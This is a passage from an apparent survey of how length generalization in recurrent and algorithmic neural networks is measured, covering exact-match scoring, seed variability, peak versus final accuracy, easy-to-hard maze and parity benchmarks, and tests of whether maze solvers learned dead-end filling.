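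Grefenstette and colleagues limited the effect of such slips by reporting, alongside exact match, the average share of each answer that the network completed before its first error. Their best LSTM copied only 1% of sequences of 65 to 128 symbols perfectly, but on average it got halfway through before making a mistake. The first mistake therefore typically came before the 50th symbol. The network had copied 98% of sequences of up to 64 symbols, so the longer input had made it worse even at positions it could handle in shorter sequences.

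### Gradual and sudden failures

Exact match can exaggerate how suddenly performance changes. On outputs of 2,000 symbols, increasing the share of correct symbols from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the exact-match score from 14% to 82%.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this to explain why some abilities of language models seemed to appear abruptly as the models grew. They tested models from the GPT-3 family on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Exact-match scores jumped at the largest sizes, but the number of wrong symbols fell smoothly. When they used more test problems, they found that the smaller models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, got some answers right. A model that scores 0% on a small test can therefore have a success rate that is low but above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote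 that errors are not really independent, but accuracy in their tests fell with length roughly as the formula implies.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey from 2025, disputes their conclusion. In its example, 4237 + 5487 = 9724, a model that answers 2724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason to keep exact match for arithmetic, where a nearly correct string may be useless. But a jump in exact match can still come from a smooth change in the error rate.

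The formula gives a rough check on whether the scoring alone could cause a collapse. With a constant error rate, a network's exact-match score falls from 90% to 10% only when the length grows about 22-fold. The stack network got 88% of 100-bit sums right, so a constant error rate would have given it about 77% at 200 bits, but it scored 0%. The LSTM's 73% at 25 bits would have become about 29% at 100 bits, but it also scored 0%. Both networks therefore made more errors per bit on longer numbers, and exact-match scoring alone did not cause the collapses.

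Sinha and colleagues found that error rates can also rise during a single long task. They gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the share of runs without an error fell below half within 15 turns when the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that share would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

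To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were right, and it fell further as they added more wrong ones. Models that reasoned before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in this way.

### Testing until the fifth error

Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, tested LSTMs on longer and longer strings until the networks failed. They trained the networks on Joulin and Mikolov's simplest counting pattern, aⁿbⁿ (n copies of a followed by n copies of b), and on two longer patterns, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ. The network reads one letter at a time and predicts which letters could come next, and it passes a string only if every prediction is right.

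They had three objections to earlier tests:

- Researchers usually drew training lengths from a uniform or geometric distribution, without much thought about whether it suited the language.
- Some reported only the shortest string a network got wrong. A network might fail at length 7 and then succeed on longer strings up to length 1,000, and this measure would miss all of its later successes.
- Test sets usually had a maximum length, which made it hard to compare networks that got everything right.

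Suzgun and colleagues paused training after every 1,000 strings and tested the network on every string in order of length, one for each n, until it had made five errors. They recorded where the first and fifth errors occurred, and repeated each experiment with ten sets of starting weights.

If a network fails on everything past a certain n, its fifth error comes four steps after its first. A much larger gap between the two means the early errors were isolated.

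In the first experiment, n ranged from 1 to 50 in training, with four different distributions:

| Training distribution | Which lengths were common | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | All equally | Best on all three patterns |
| U-shaped | Very short and very long | Better than the two skewed distributions on the three- and four-letter patterns |
| Right-tailed | Short | Learned at least up to n = 50 |
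| Left-tailed | Long | Errors within the training range on the three- and four-letter patterns |

The fifth error showed that networks trained mostly on long strings had learned many strings of the four-letter pattern and had trouble mainly with a few short ones. Those short strings were rare in training, since n is 5 or less only about once in 25,000 draws under the left-tailed distribution. Someone who looked only at the first error might conclude that the networks had failed to learn the pattern.

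The second experiment compared training ranges of 1 to 30, 1 to 50 and 50 to 100. Wider ranges generally led to success on longer strings. Networks trained on 50 to 100 also learned shorter strings for the two- and three-letter patterns, so they extrapolated in both directions. On the three-letter pattern, they did slightly better than the other networks but always failed on the shortest string, so their first error was at n = 1, the worst possible result by that measure.

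That string is unusual because the network has to predict c right after the first b, whereas in every longer string it has to predict another b. A network trained only on n of 50 or more never had to do this in training.

Suzgun and colleagues also found that the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, was a poor guide to the string length at which a network would first fail. They trained ten networks on the three-letter pattern with the same settings and different starting weights. All ten reached a similar loss, but each made its first error at a different length. Larger networks learned faster and gave steadier results during training, but didn't necessarily handle longer strings.

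One large network's near miss scores very differently depending on the error measure. Given 1,000 copies of a and then 1,000 of b, the network predicted the end of the string three letters too soon. It got 1,997 of its 2,000 predictions right, or 99.85%, but failed the string as a whole. Some of its internal values rose with each a and fell with each b, so it was counting, though not precisely enough.

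*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) reports similar limits on longer strings. Recurrent networks that had done well on strings of up to 100 symbols were tested on 100 strings of 1,000 symbols, and all but one failed. The exception had a lower average score than the others, so it could not have been identified from the shorter tests. For the very long strings, the paper reports where each model first failed instead of an accuracy score.

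### Breaking points for tasks with many inputs

At most lengths, there are too many addition problems to test them all, so researchers test only a sample. The length at which they first find an error then depends on how many problems they try.

Suppose a network has a 0.01% chance of error on each symbol, independent of the other symbols. If researchers test one problem at each length, starting from 1, the first error has about an even chance of appearing by length 117. If they test 100 problems at each length, it has about an even chance of appearing by length 11. The same network would still get half its answers right at length 6,931.

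An accuracy threshold avoids this problem, because more tests make the estimate more precise without systematically shifting it. Price and colleagues used one when they measured the carry length at which half of a network's answers were wrong.

A curve of accuracy against length shows whether accuracy fell gradually or all at once, which a single breaking point doesn't, and lets readers choose a threshold that suits their use. It can also reveal failures on short inputs, as it did for the improved Neural GPUs of Freivalds and Liepins.

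Measuring accuracy at several lengths need not take much more computation than a single long test. The Neural GPU's computation grows with the square of the input length, so testing the same number of problems at 20, 40, 80 and so on takes about a third more computation than testing at the longest length alone. Doubling the length each time also locates the length at which accuracy starts to fail to within a factor of two. If accuracy is still perfect at the longest length the hardware can handle, researchers can report that length as a lower bound on where the model fails.

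### A protocol with seven seeds and five lengths

In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) tested their networks much more strictly than most early groups did. The networks read a sequence of digits from 0 to 4 and, after each digit, output the remainder of the running total divided by 5. The training sequences had 1 to 40 digits.

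They trained each main design with the same seven seeds, numbered 42 to 48, and stopped every run after 40,000 updates. Their primary results come from the last checkpoint, which is the set of weights saved at the end of training. In a second analysis, they used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on sequences of 40 digits. They never used scores on longer sequences to choose a checkpoint.

Every network was tested on the same 1,024 sequences at each of five lengths: 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The score is the share of sequences for which the network gives the right final remainder; guessing scores 20%. Random sequences are a fair test here because every digit affects the final remainder.

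They compared a recurrent network that could look back only a few positions at a time with two modified versions. One could look further back at the network's internal states in its top layer. The other, their own proposal, could look further back at the proposed changes to its memory and make a small correction to each new one. These are the mean scores and standard deviations across the seven seeds:

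| Network | Length 40 | Length 80 | Length 160 | Length 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range network | 98.8% ± 0.6 | 69.2% ± 22.4 | 33.3% ± 16.3 | 22.9% ± 5.6 |
| Longer view of internal states | 99.1% ± 1.2 | 74.8% ± 6.2 | 29.8% ± 14.6 | 23.0% ± 5.8 |
| Longer view of memory changes | 99.2% ± 0.4 | 70.8% ± 8.3 | 30.7% ± 15.1 | 21.3% ± 3.3 |

If Goo and colleagues had stopped testing at length 40, all three designs would have looked nearly perfect. If they had stopped at 80, the designs might have seemed to extrapolate fairly well, with scores of around 70%. But accuracy fell to about 30% at 160 and was close to guessing at 320. Goo and colleagues point out that the standard deviations at 320 are small because most of the networks were failing in the same way, not because they were reliable.

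They also published the score of every run. These are the results for the short-range network:

| Seed | Length 40 | Length 80 | Length 160 | Length 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 98.9% | 83.4% | 58.6% | 34.3% |
| 43 | 100.0% | 85.6% | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| 44 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 19.5% | 21.8% |
| 45 | 99.0% | 86.3% | 53.5% | 25.7% |
| 46 | 98.1% | 33.1% | 18.4% | 21.3% |
| 47 | 98.4% | 86.6% | 33.0% | 17.7% |
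| 48 | 98.4% | 65.2% | 26.4% | 20.4% |

The best run depends on the test length. Seed 43 was best at 40, seed 47 at 80, and seed 42 at 160 and 320. Four runs scored between 83% and 87% at length 80 but ranged from 24% to 59% at 160. With 1,024 test sequences, a network that guesses will usually score between 17.5% and 22.5%, so only seeds 42 and 45 were clearly above chance at 320.

The scores also fell faster than a constant error rate would explain. If every extra digit were equally likely to introduce an error into the running total, the margin over guessing would shrink by about the same factor with every 80 digits. Based on each run's score at length 80, the average at length 160 would then be about 56%, but Goo and colleagues measured 33%.

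Their main claim is that attention to memory changes makes results at length 80 more consistent across seeds. The test of this claim was not fully independent, because they chose the size of the correction from three values partly for its smaller spread on seeds 42 to 44, then included those seeds in the final seven. On the four seeds they added afterwards, the standard deviation was still much smaller, about 10 points compared with 25 for the short-range network. The claim therefore holds on the new seeds, although four is a small sample. The other modified network had an even smaller spread over all seven seeds, so the benefit isn't specific to their design.

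The choice of checkpoint also affected which network had the higher average at length 80. At the last checkpoint, their design was slightly ahead of the short-range network, 70.8% to 69.2%. With checkpoints chosen by loss at length 40, the short-range network was ahead, 74.9% to 71.8%.

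## Fixed easy and hard test sets, and the choice of iteration count

In the early studies, each group made its own test problems, and most did not state how many. In 2021 a team led by researchers at the University of Maryland released shared sets of easy and hard problems, so that different groups could train and test on the same data. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples*, describe three kinds of problem: strings of bits, mazes and chess puzzles. The bit-string task is running parity, which they call prefix sums. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues divided the problems like this:

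| Problem | Easy problems, for training | Hard problems, for testing | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 10,000 strings of 32 bits | 10,000 strings each of 40 and 44 bits | Every output bit right |
| Mazes | 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 squares | 10,000 mazes of 13 × 13 squares | Every pixel right |
| Chess puzzles | 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 | 100,000 puzzles rated above 1,385 | Both squares of the best move right |

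To make a 9 × 9 maze, a program starts with a 5 × 5 grid of junctions and puts walls between all of them. It then moves at random to neighbouring junctions it hasn't visited, removing the walls it crosses, and turns back only when there are none left. This leaves exactly one path between any two points. A 13 × 13 maze has 49 junctions instead of 25. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) had introduced these mazes and reported that fewer than 0.5% of the mazes in each training set were duplicates and that no maze appeared in both training and testing.

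The chess puzzles come from the website Lichess, and each has a single best move according to a chess engine. A puzzle's rating rises when players fail to solve it and falls when they succeed. Every board is 8 × 8, so harder puzzles are not larger, and Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be a poor guide to how much computation a puzzle needs. The chess results are therefore harder to interpret as evidence about learned algorithms than the results on the other two tasks.

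### Results with and without extra iterations

The recurrent networks in this work pass a problem through one layer, apply a block of four layers repeatedly, and use three more layers to produce the answer. The iteration count is the number of times a network applies the block. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared these networks with feed-forward ones. Feed-forward networks can have as many layers, but each layer has its own weights, so they cannot run longer than they did in training.

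Longer strings need more iterations because information moves only one position per layer. After t iterations, an output bit can depend on input bits up to 4t + 4 positions away. The last parity bit of a 512-bit string depends on the first input bit, 511 positions back, so a network of this kind needs at least 127 iterations to compute it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues first tested the networks on 40-bit strings without extra iterations:

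| Iterations in training and testing | Recurrent network | Feed-forward network of the same depth |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25.0% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| 11 | 35.2% | 22.8% |

A network that got the first 32 bits right and guessed the other eight would score only 0.4%, so all of these networks extrapolated to some degree. The recurrent networks were only slightly better than the feed-forward ones until they ran for more iterations, which raised their accuracy on the longer strings above 90%. Adding layers to the feed-forward networks did not raise their accuracy as much. The best scores among networks with up to 528 layers were 53% on 40 bits and 27% on 44.

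The maze results were similar. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the 13 × 13 mazes when run for 20 iterations, and more than 70% when run for 25. Extra iterations helped only modestly on chess.

Schwarzschild and colleagues reported averages over several trials, with their standard errors, instead of the best run. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials. Because they wrote only "several trials", readers cannot calculate how much the runs differed. At nine iterations, the standard error of 3.0 points would mean a standard deviation of about 7 points with five trials, or 9 with ten.

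The averages also leave out some failed runs. Training on prefix sums was unstable, and Schwarzschild and colleagues kept only networks that answered every training string correctly. This filter uses no hard problems, so anyone could apply it before using a network. But the averages don't show what share of training runs fail, and that share could be large.

### When to read the answer

A recurrent network can produce an answer after every iteration, so testers have to decide which one to use. Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the answer based on the network's confidence. For a maze, they averaged its confidence over all the pixels at each iteration and took the answer from the iteration with the highest average. This rule can choose a different iteration for each problem, but it does not use the correct answers to do so, so it does not inflate the score. If a network became very confident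 in wrong answers, the rule would pick them and the score would fall.

The choice of iteration count matters because running a network for too many iterations can make it less accurate, which researchers call overthinking. In one example from the 2021 study, a network had solved a maze correctly by its seventh iteration but got a few pixels wrong by its ninth.

Let a(t) be the share of test problems that a network gets right after t iterations. Two summaries are common:

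peak accuracy = the largest a(t) for any t up to T

final accuracy = a(T)

Here T is the last iteration, which researchers should fix before testing. Peak accuracy is always at least as high as final accuracy, and the gap between them measures overthinking.

Reporting only the peak accuracy repeats the problem of picking the best of many training runs by its score on the long test, because researchers need the answers to the hard problems to find the peak. Luck is a smaller problem here. With 10,000 test problems, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most half a percentage point, so choosing the best of a few hundred iterations cannot raise the score much by chance.

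### Strings of 512 bits and mazes of 201 × 201

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) wanted accuracy to stay high however long a network ran, so in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* they made two changes to the 2021 design.

The original network receives the problem only at the start, so it has to keep the problem in its internal state, where small errors at each iteration can gradually corrupt it. Bansal and colleagues fed the problem back in at every iteration, a technique they call recall. The network can then use the problem to correct errors in its state.

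They also changed the training, because a network trained to finish in exactly 30 iterations may learn steps that work only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth. In progressive training, the program runs the network for a random number of iterations, treats the resulting state as a new starting point, and trains the network to reach the answer from there in a random number of further iterations. The two numbers add up to at most 30. This rewards steps that improve an answer at any stage.

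With both changes, the network's state shifts less and less as it runs and appears to settle at a fixed point, a state that the repeated block leaves unchanged. Once settled, the network gives the same answer at every later iteration, so the choice of when to stop no longer matters much.

Bansal and colleagues trained on the same 32-bit strings, 9 × 9 mazes and 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, with at most 30 iterations. The accuracies here are peak values, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the solution exactly. The chess scores are for the 100,000 puzzles just harder than those used in training.

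| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits | 13 × 13 mazes | 59 × 59 mazes | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 27.2% | 0% | 38.2% | 0% | 61.2% |
| 2021 design | 94.6% | 0% | 85.6% | 0% | 78.8% |
| With progressive training only | 97.7% | 11.3% | 86.1% | 0% | 82.3% |
| With recall only | 99.97% | 96.2% | 99.9% | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| With both | 99.96% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 82.7% |

The larger tests revealed differences that the smaller ones did not. The 2021 design did nearly as well as the newer ones on 48-bit strings, but it solved none of the 512-bit strings. The two networks with recall were indistinguishable on 13 × 13 mazes, but on 59 × 59 mazes progressive training added almost 15 points and reduced the reported spread between runs from 15.1 points to 0.7.

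The scores of the best networks do not depend much on choosing the right iteration, because their accuracy stayed flat after the peak. But on chess, the networks that lacked either change lost much of their accuracy after about 70 iterations.

Bansal and colleagues then tested their networks on 100 mazes of 201 × 201 squares, each with 10,201 junctions. The networks solved 74% of them, and the Wilson interval for the true rate is 65% to 82%. A maze counted as solved only if all 166,464 pixels in the image were correct. Twenty of the mazes had a single wrong pixel, and none had more than seven.

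This is much stronger evidence for an existence claim than the 2021 results. The networks trained on mazes with 25 junctions, using no more than 30 iterations, and then ran for around 2,000 iterations on the largest test mazes.

Bansal and colleagues also used only easy problems to choose which version of each network to test. They set aside 20% of the easy training data and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on it. But some design decisions depended on hard problems. They chose the width of the prefix-sum networks, the number of values stored at each position, partly because it was enough to solve 512-bit strings. They showed that accuracy had levelled off around that width, so choosing it this way probably inflated the result very little. However, making that check required the answers to some long strings.

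They also left out runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on the training data. For prefix sums, this removed 6 of the 20 networks with progressive training but no recall, and none from the other groups. It also removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of all chess networks. The published chess accuracy of 82.7% is therefore an average over runs that learned the easy puzzles, and someone training one network would have about an even chance of getting such a run.

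### Counting how often training succeeds

In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) trained the network with recall on prefix sums 30 times, each time from different starting weights, and tested each trained network on 10,000 strings of 512 bits. Only 2 of the 30 got more than 90% of the strings right.

This result is consistent with the 97% that Bansal and colleagues reported, because these networks were much narrower, with 32 values per position instead of 400. Bear and colleagues found that narrow networks often failed to learn even the training problems. Wider ones were more likely to learn them, but their training error sometimes jumped, and some runs never recovered.

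They traced the trouble to the size of the network's internal state, which the earlier design does not limit. If each iteration made the state 5% larger, it would be about four times its original size after the 30 iterations used in training, which a network can tolerate. After 500 iterations it would be about 40 billion times its original size. A network can therefore work well on short problems and fail on long ones only because the long ones need more iterations.

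Their remedy was to constrain the repeated block so that each iteration brings any two possible states closer together. If G is the block, x is the problem, and u and v are two states, they require

‖G(u, x) − G(v, x)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖

for some K below 1. After m iterations, the distance between the two states has shrunk to at most K^m times its starting value. With K = 0.99, for example, less than 1% of it remains after 500 iterations. A standard theorem then guarantees that the network settles at one fixed point for each problem, whatever state it starts from. Bear and colleagues kept K close to 1 because a network that settles too quickly has no time to pass information across a large problem.

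With the constraint and a few smaller changes to the network, 28 of 30 runs scored above 90% on 512-bit strings. At this width, Wilson's formula gives a true success rate of 79% to 98% for the new design and 2% to 21% for the old one. The difference is far too large to be chance, but it reflects all the changes, not just the constraint.

The guarantee is only that the network's answer will stop changing. It could settle on a wrong answer, and two of the constrained networks still scored below 90%.

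The maze experiments also show that papers can use the same data set but run different tests. When Bear and colleagues trained their design on 9 × 9 mazes, it often learned trivial solutions that did not carry over to larger ones. They trained on 17 × 17 mazes instead and tested 14 runs of each design on 33 × 33 mazes. This is a much smaller jump than the one from 9 × 9 to 59 × 59 in 2022, so the two sets of results cannot be compared directly.

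### Peak and final accuracy in 2026

Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, report both peak and final accuracy, which makes overthinking easy to see. They compare standard training with their own method, DART, on networks with recall. DART adds a second network that learns to distinguish the first network's answers from slightly blurred versions of the correct ones. The first network is trained both to give the correct answer and to make its answers hard to distinguish from the blurred ones.

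Standard training peaked at 99.9% on 13 × 13 mazes and reached 73.9% ± 26.0 on 31 × 31 mazes. Tran and colleagues explain that on the larger mazes, one run nearly solved the task and another stalled at about 47.9%.

They do not state the number of seeds, but we can work out that this result came from two runs. If one scored 47.9%, the other must have scored 99.9% to give the mean of 73.9%, and half the gap between them is 26.0 points, exactly the published spread. Their chess results also list two peak iterations for each method, one per run. The same calculation fails for the DART result on the same mazes, 99.91% ± 0.13, because it would put one of the two runs above 100%. That result must come from more runs or from a different formula for the spread.

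The average of 73.9% therefore describes neither network. One success in two runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 91%. DART's runs on these mazes all did well, but even three successes in three runs would be compatible with a true rate as low as 44%.

The choice of iteration made almost no difference on the mazes. After 300 iterations, standard training still averaged 73.9%, so the weaker run had not found good answers and then lost them on a large scale. On chess it made an enormous difference:

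| Training method | Peak accuracy | After 40 iterations | Final accuracy, after 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.8% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Standard with evenly softened answers | 79.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standard with randomly blurred answers | 82.2% | 80.9% | 79.3% |
| Standard with progressive training | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| DART | 84.8% | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| DART with progressive training | 83.6% | 83.6% | 83.5% |

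DART ranks first in peak accuracy but only fourth in final accuracy. A study that reported only final scores would have made it look close to useless.

Peak accuracy is somewhat realistic in this case. Both standard runs peaked at 30 iterations, the number used in training, so a person could have stopped there without knowing the answers to the hard problems. Stopping at the training number would fail on larger mazes, which need more iterations than the training problems.

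Tran and colleagues also give a more generous measure, the share of problems that a network solves at any iteration. In a sample of 512 chess puzzles, a network with standard training found the right move at some iteration for 84.8%, but its answer at the last iteration was wrong for every puzzle. To achieve 84.8% in practice, someone would have to pick the best iteration for each puzzle, which requires knowing the answers.

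Standard training did worse here than in 2022, even on smaller mazes:

| Networks with recall | Bansal and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 13 × 13 mazes | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Standard training, larger mazes | 82.7% ± 15.1 at 59 × 59 | 73.9% ± 26.0 at 31 × 31 |
| Progressive training, larger mazes | 97.3% ± 0.7 at 59 × 59 | 75.0% ± 16.7 at 31 × 31 |
| Standard training, chess | 82.1% | 80.8% |

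The two studies differ in many ways. Tran and colleagues used two layers in the repeated block instead of four. For chess, they used 128 values per position instead of 512 and trained on the 500,000 easiest puzzles instead of 600,000. Bansal and colleagues excluded maze runs in which the network had not learned the training problems. No experiment tested these differences separately, so the cause of the lower scores is unknown. Two runs are also too few to establish the average score of a method whose results vary this much.

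Tran and colleagues chose their maze and chess checkpoints by accuracy on held-out training data, as in 2022. In a third experiment, they trained another kind of recurrent network on Sudoku grids with 20% of the cells blank and tested it on grids with 30%, 40% and 50% blank. They chose its checkpoints using puzzles that were separate from the test puzzles but had the same share of blanks, so the choice still required the answers to hard puzzles.

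### The CLRS benchmark

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced another fixed test, which covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, including ones for sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. It represents each problem as a graph, which is a set of points, called nodes, and the connections between them. Networks train on 1,000 random problems with 16 nodes and are tested on 32 problems with 64 nodes. The test has 64 times as many problems for algorithms that give one answer for the whole graph.

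The benchmark set the iteration count for the first networks using hints supplied with each problem. The hints record the algorithm's intermediate steps, and their number determined how long a network ran in the test. The networks therefore did not have to work out how much computation a larger problem needed.

Most scores count parts of an answer, such as the prediction for each node, instead of whole answers. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that earlier methods had high accuracy on nodes but poor accuracy on whole graphs for two of the algorithms. If a network gets 99% of nodes right and its errors are independent, it solves only about 53% of 64-node graphs completely. Even if it solved all 32 test graphs, its true failure rate could be as high as 9%.

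The best of the original networks averaged about 51%. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) reported 96.6% and also tested problems with up to 256 nodes. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, November 2026) reported 97.0% over three seeds, without using hints in training.

Mohsenvand traced one of the largest remaining weaknesses to the training data. The task was to find groups of nodes that can all reach one another, and small random graphs rarely contain some important cases. Adding small graphs on which several saved networks disagreed raised the score from 90.0% to 97.1%. Because the added graphs were all small, the improvement came from covering rare cases, not from training on larger problems.

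### Random strings and one kind of maze

The shared data sets fixed several faults of the early tests. Readers know how many problems each hard set contains, so they can work out which failure rates a perfect score rules out. Researchers usually require an exact match, generally report averages, and mostly choose checkpoints without looking at hard problems.

Public test sets also create a new risk, because researchers who have seen how earlier designs score on 512-bit strings can keep adjusting new ones until they do well on the same strings. Testing on fresh strings of that length would remove any luck from the scores, but not the advantage of having chosen a design with that length in mind.

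The test strings are still uniformly random. This is less of a problem for parity than for addition, because every bit affects the parity, but random strings rarely contain long runs of one symbol. About one 512-bit string in 4,200 has 20 or more zeros in a row, and about one in 4.4 million has 30 or more. A network could get all 10,000 test strings right and still compute the wrong parity for a string with a long run of zeros.

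A single program generates all the mazes, which limits their variety. It can never produce a maze shaped like a comb, with one main corridor and several long dead ends side by side. When the program reached the end of one dead end, it would find an unvisited junction next to it and break through the wall before turning back. Larger test mazes have more junctions, but the same layouts remain impossible.

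Every test maze also has exactly one path between its start and end. A network can find that path by repeatedly filling in dead ends until only the path is left, without comparing route lengths. The same method would leave several routes open in a maze with loops. A perfect score on these mazes therefore cannot show that a network has learned to find shortest paths in general, and researchers who tried other kinds of maze in 2024 found failures.

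## Tests of whether the network follows the algorithm

On mazes with a single route, filling in dead ends and searching for the shortest path always give the same answer, so testing a network on larger mazes of this kind can't show which one it uses. To find out more, researchers have changed the problems in ways other than size, interfered with networks while they were running, and tried to prove that a trained network is right on every input.

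### Mazes with new start points and loops

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) retested two published maze solvers, DT-Net and PI-Net. DT-Net is Bansal and colleagues' best maze network, which uses recall and progressive training. PI-Net, from *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022), is an equilibrium model, in which a numerical solver searches for a state that the network's repeated block leaves unchanged. Both networks have about 780,000 weights and were trained on the same 9 × 9 mazes.

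On ordinary mazes, the retest confirmed the earlier results. Knutson and colleagues used 100 mazes of each size from 9 × 9 to 99 × 99, and DT-Net solved all of them when it ran for 3,000 iterations. PI-Net did almost as well on mazes up to 59 × 59 but worse on larger ones. PI-Net's score depended heavily on how many past states its solver was allowed to store. With a limit of 40, which appears to have been the original setting, it failed on every 49 × 49 maze, so Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000.

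Every training maze had started at a dead end, a square with only one way out. When Knutson and colleagues allowed other start points, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. With 100 mazes, the Wilson intervals are 63% to 80% and 88% to 97%. Running the networks for more iterations did not help. The failure rate stayed about the same on larger mazes but rose with the number of ways out of the start square.

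Many of the mistakes were in the start square or right beside it, possibly because the network had learned to mark every open square next to the start. The training mazes always started at dead ends, so the only open square next to the start was on the path. Marking it would have caused no mistakes in training, or on larger mazes that also started at dead ends. This can't be the whole explanation, because some answers were missing large parts of the path.

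Knutson and colleagues also added loops to the mazes by removing each remaining wall between junctions with a fixed probability. A maze with loops can have several routes, and they counted an answer as correct only if it was a shortest valid path. Both networks' accuracy fell quickly as the number of loops grew, and running them for more than 30 iterations made no difference.

### Agreement with dead-end filling

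When DT-Net got these mazes wrong, it left the loops in its answers. Loops also remain after dead-end filling, which blocks every open square with only one open neighbour, except the start and the end, until no such squares remain. A loop contains no dead ends, so the method never removes it.

Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of varying sizes and numbers of loops. DT-Net gave exactly the same output on 98.8% of them, including some that both the algorithm and the network got wrong. Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared correct answers, because any correct method gives the correct answers but few methods would leave in exactly the same loops. PI-Net seldom matched exactly, but its answers often looked like those of dead-end filling with some pieces missing.

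But dead-end filling solves every loop-free maze, wherever the start point is, so DT-Net's agreement with the method on those mazes equals its accuracy. That accuracy was only 72% on 9 × 9 mazes with unrestricted start points, so the 98.8% figure depends on which mazes the comparison included. Knutson and colleagues concluded that DT-Net had approximately learned dead-end filling. They also pointed out that matching a method's intermediate steps would be stronger evidence than matching its final answers, and cited a 2023 study that offers some evidence of such a match for DT-Net.

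They suggested that the failures on loops may be a case of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but differs from the one its designers intended. The designers wanted the network to find the shortest path, but in the training data the shortest path was always the only path.

### Retraining on mazes with loops

To see whether putting loops in the training data would remedy this, Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9 × 9 mazes with various numbers of loops. They also trained IT-Net, a simpler equilibrium model, in place of PI-Net, whose training code was hard to adapt.

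Removing 1% of the walls in the training mazes greatly improved DT-Net's accuracy over the full range of test mazes. A 9 × 9 maze has 16 removable walls, so about 15% of the training mazes (1 − 0.99¹⁶) would have contained a loop.

However, as the number of loops in training grew, both designs became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Their answers also became less consistent, and Knutson and colleagues could not match them to any known method. Larger mazes may be harder partly because they have more walls to remove, which creates more loops. At the same 1% removal rate, a 59 × 59 maze has about eight loops on average, while most of the 9 × 9 training mazes have none.

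These results come from few training runs. Knutson and colleagues tried many settings, presented the best networks as examples, and seem to have trained only one network of each design for each level of looping. Because runs can vary widely, small differences between these networks mean little. The improvement from the first few loops is harder to attribute to chance.

### Interfering with a network while it runs

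Bansal and colleagues tested how their networks responded to changes in the middle of a computation. They let a network work on a 48-bit parity problem for 50 iterations and then flipped one input bit, which flips the correct output at that position and every later one. Networks with recall, which receive the problem again at every iteration, corrected their answers. The earlier the flipped bit was in the string, the longer the correction took, as expected if it has to travel along the string.

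They interfered with maze solvers in three ways. After one iteration, they either added random noise to the network's internal state or set the state to zero. In a third test, they replaced the state after 50 iterations with one from a different maze. The table shows the share of 13 × 13 mazes solved, with the average number of iterations needed in brackets.

| Network | No interference | Noise | Erased state | State from another maze |
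|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 design | 87% (27.7) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With progressive training only | 95% (16.9) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With recall only | 100% (23.5) | 100% (35.7) | 96% (35.0) | 97% (33.9) |
| With both | 100% (22.1) | 100% (25.1) | 100% (22.5) | 100% (28.8) |

Bansal and colleagues also erased the internal state of networks with recall that had already solved a maze, and the networks could find the path again. When the researchers moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected their answers within a few iterations.

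Some of the zeros in the table are weak evidence of what the networks had learned. A network without recall receives the maze only at the beginning, so no algorithm could recover the path once the network's state is erased or replaced. The failures under noise are more informative, because noise may leave some of the information in the state intact.

Recovery shows that a network can reach the answer from the problem itself, even when its state is wrong, without relying on a memorised sequence of steps from a particular starting state. Many procedures have this useful property, including incorrect ones. Dead-end filling, for example, would also recover from an erased state, but it would still leave every loop in the maze. Bansal and colleagues also gave their networks random noise in place of a maze. The states of those with recall again changed less and less, so a state that settles down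 is not evidence that the network has solved anything.

### Path independence

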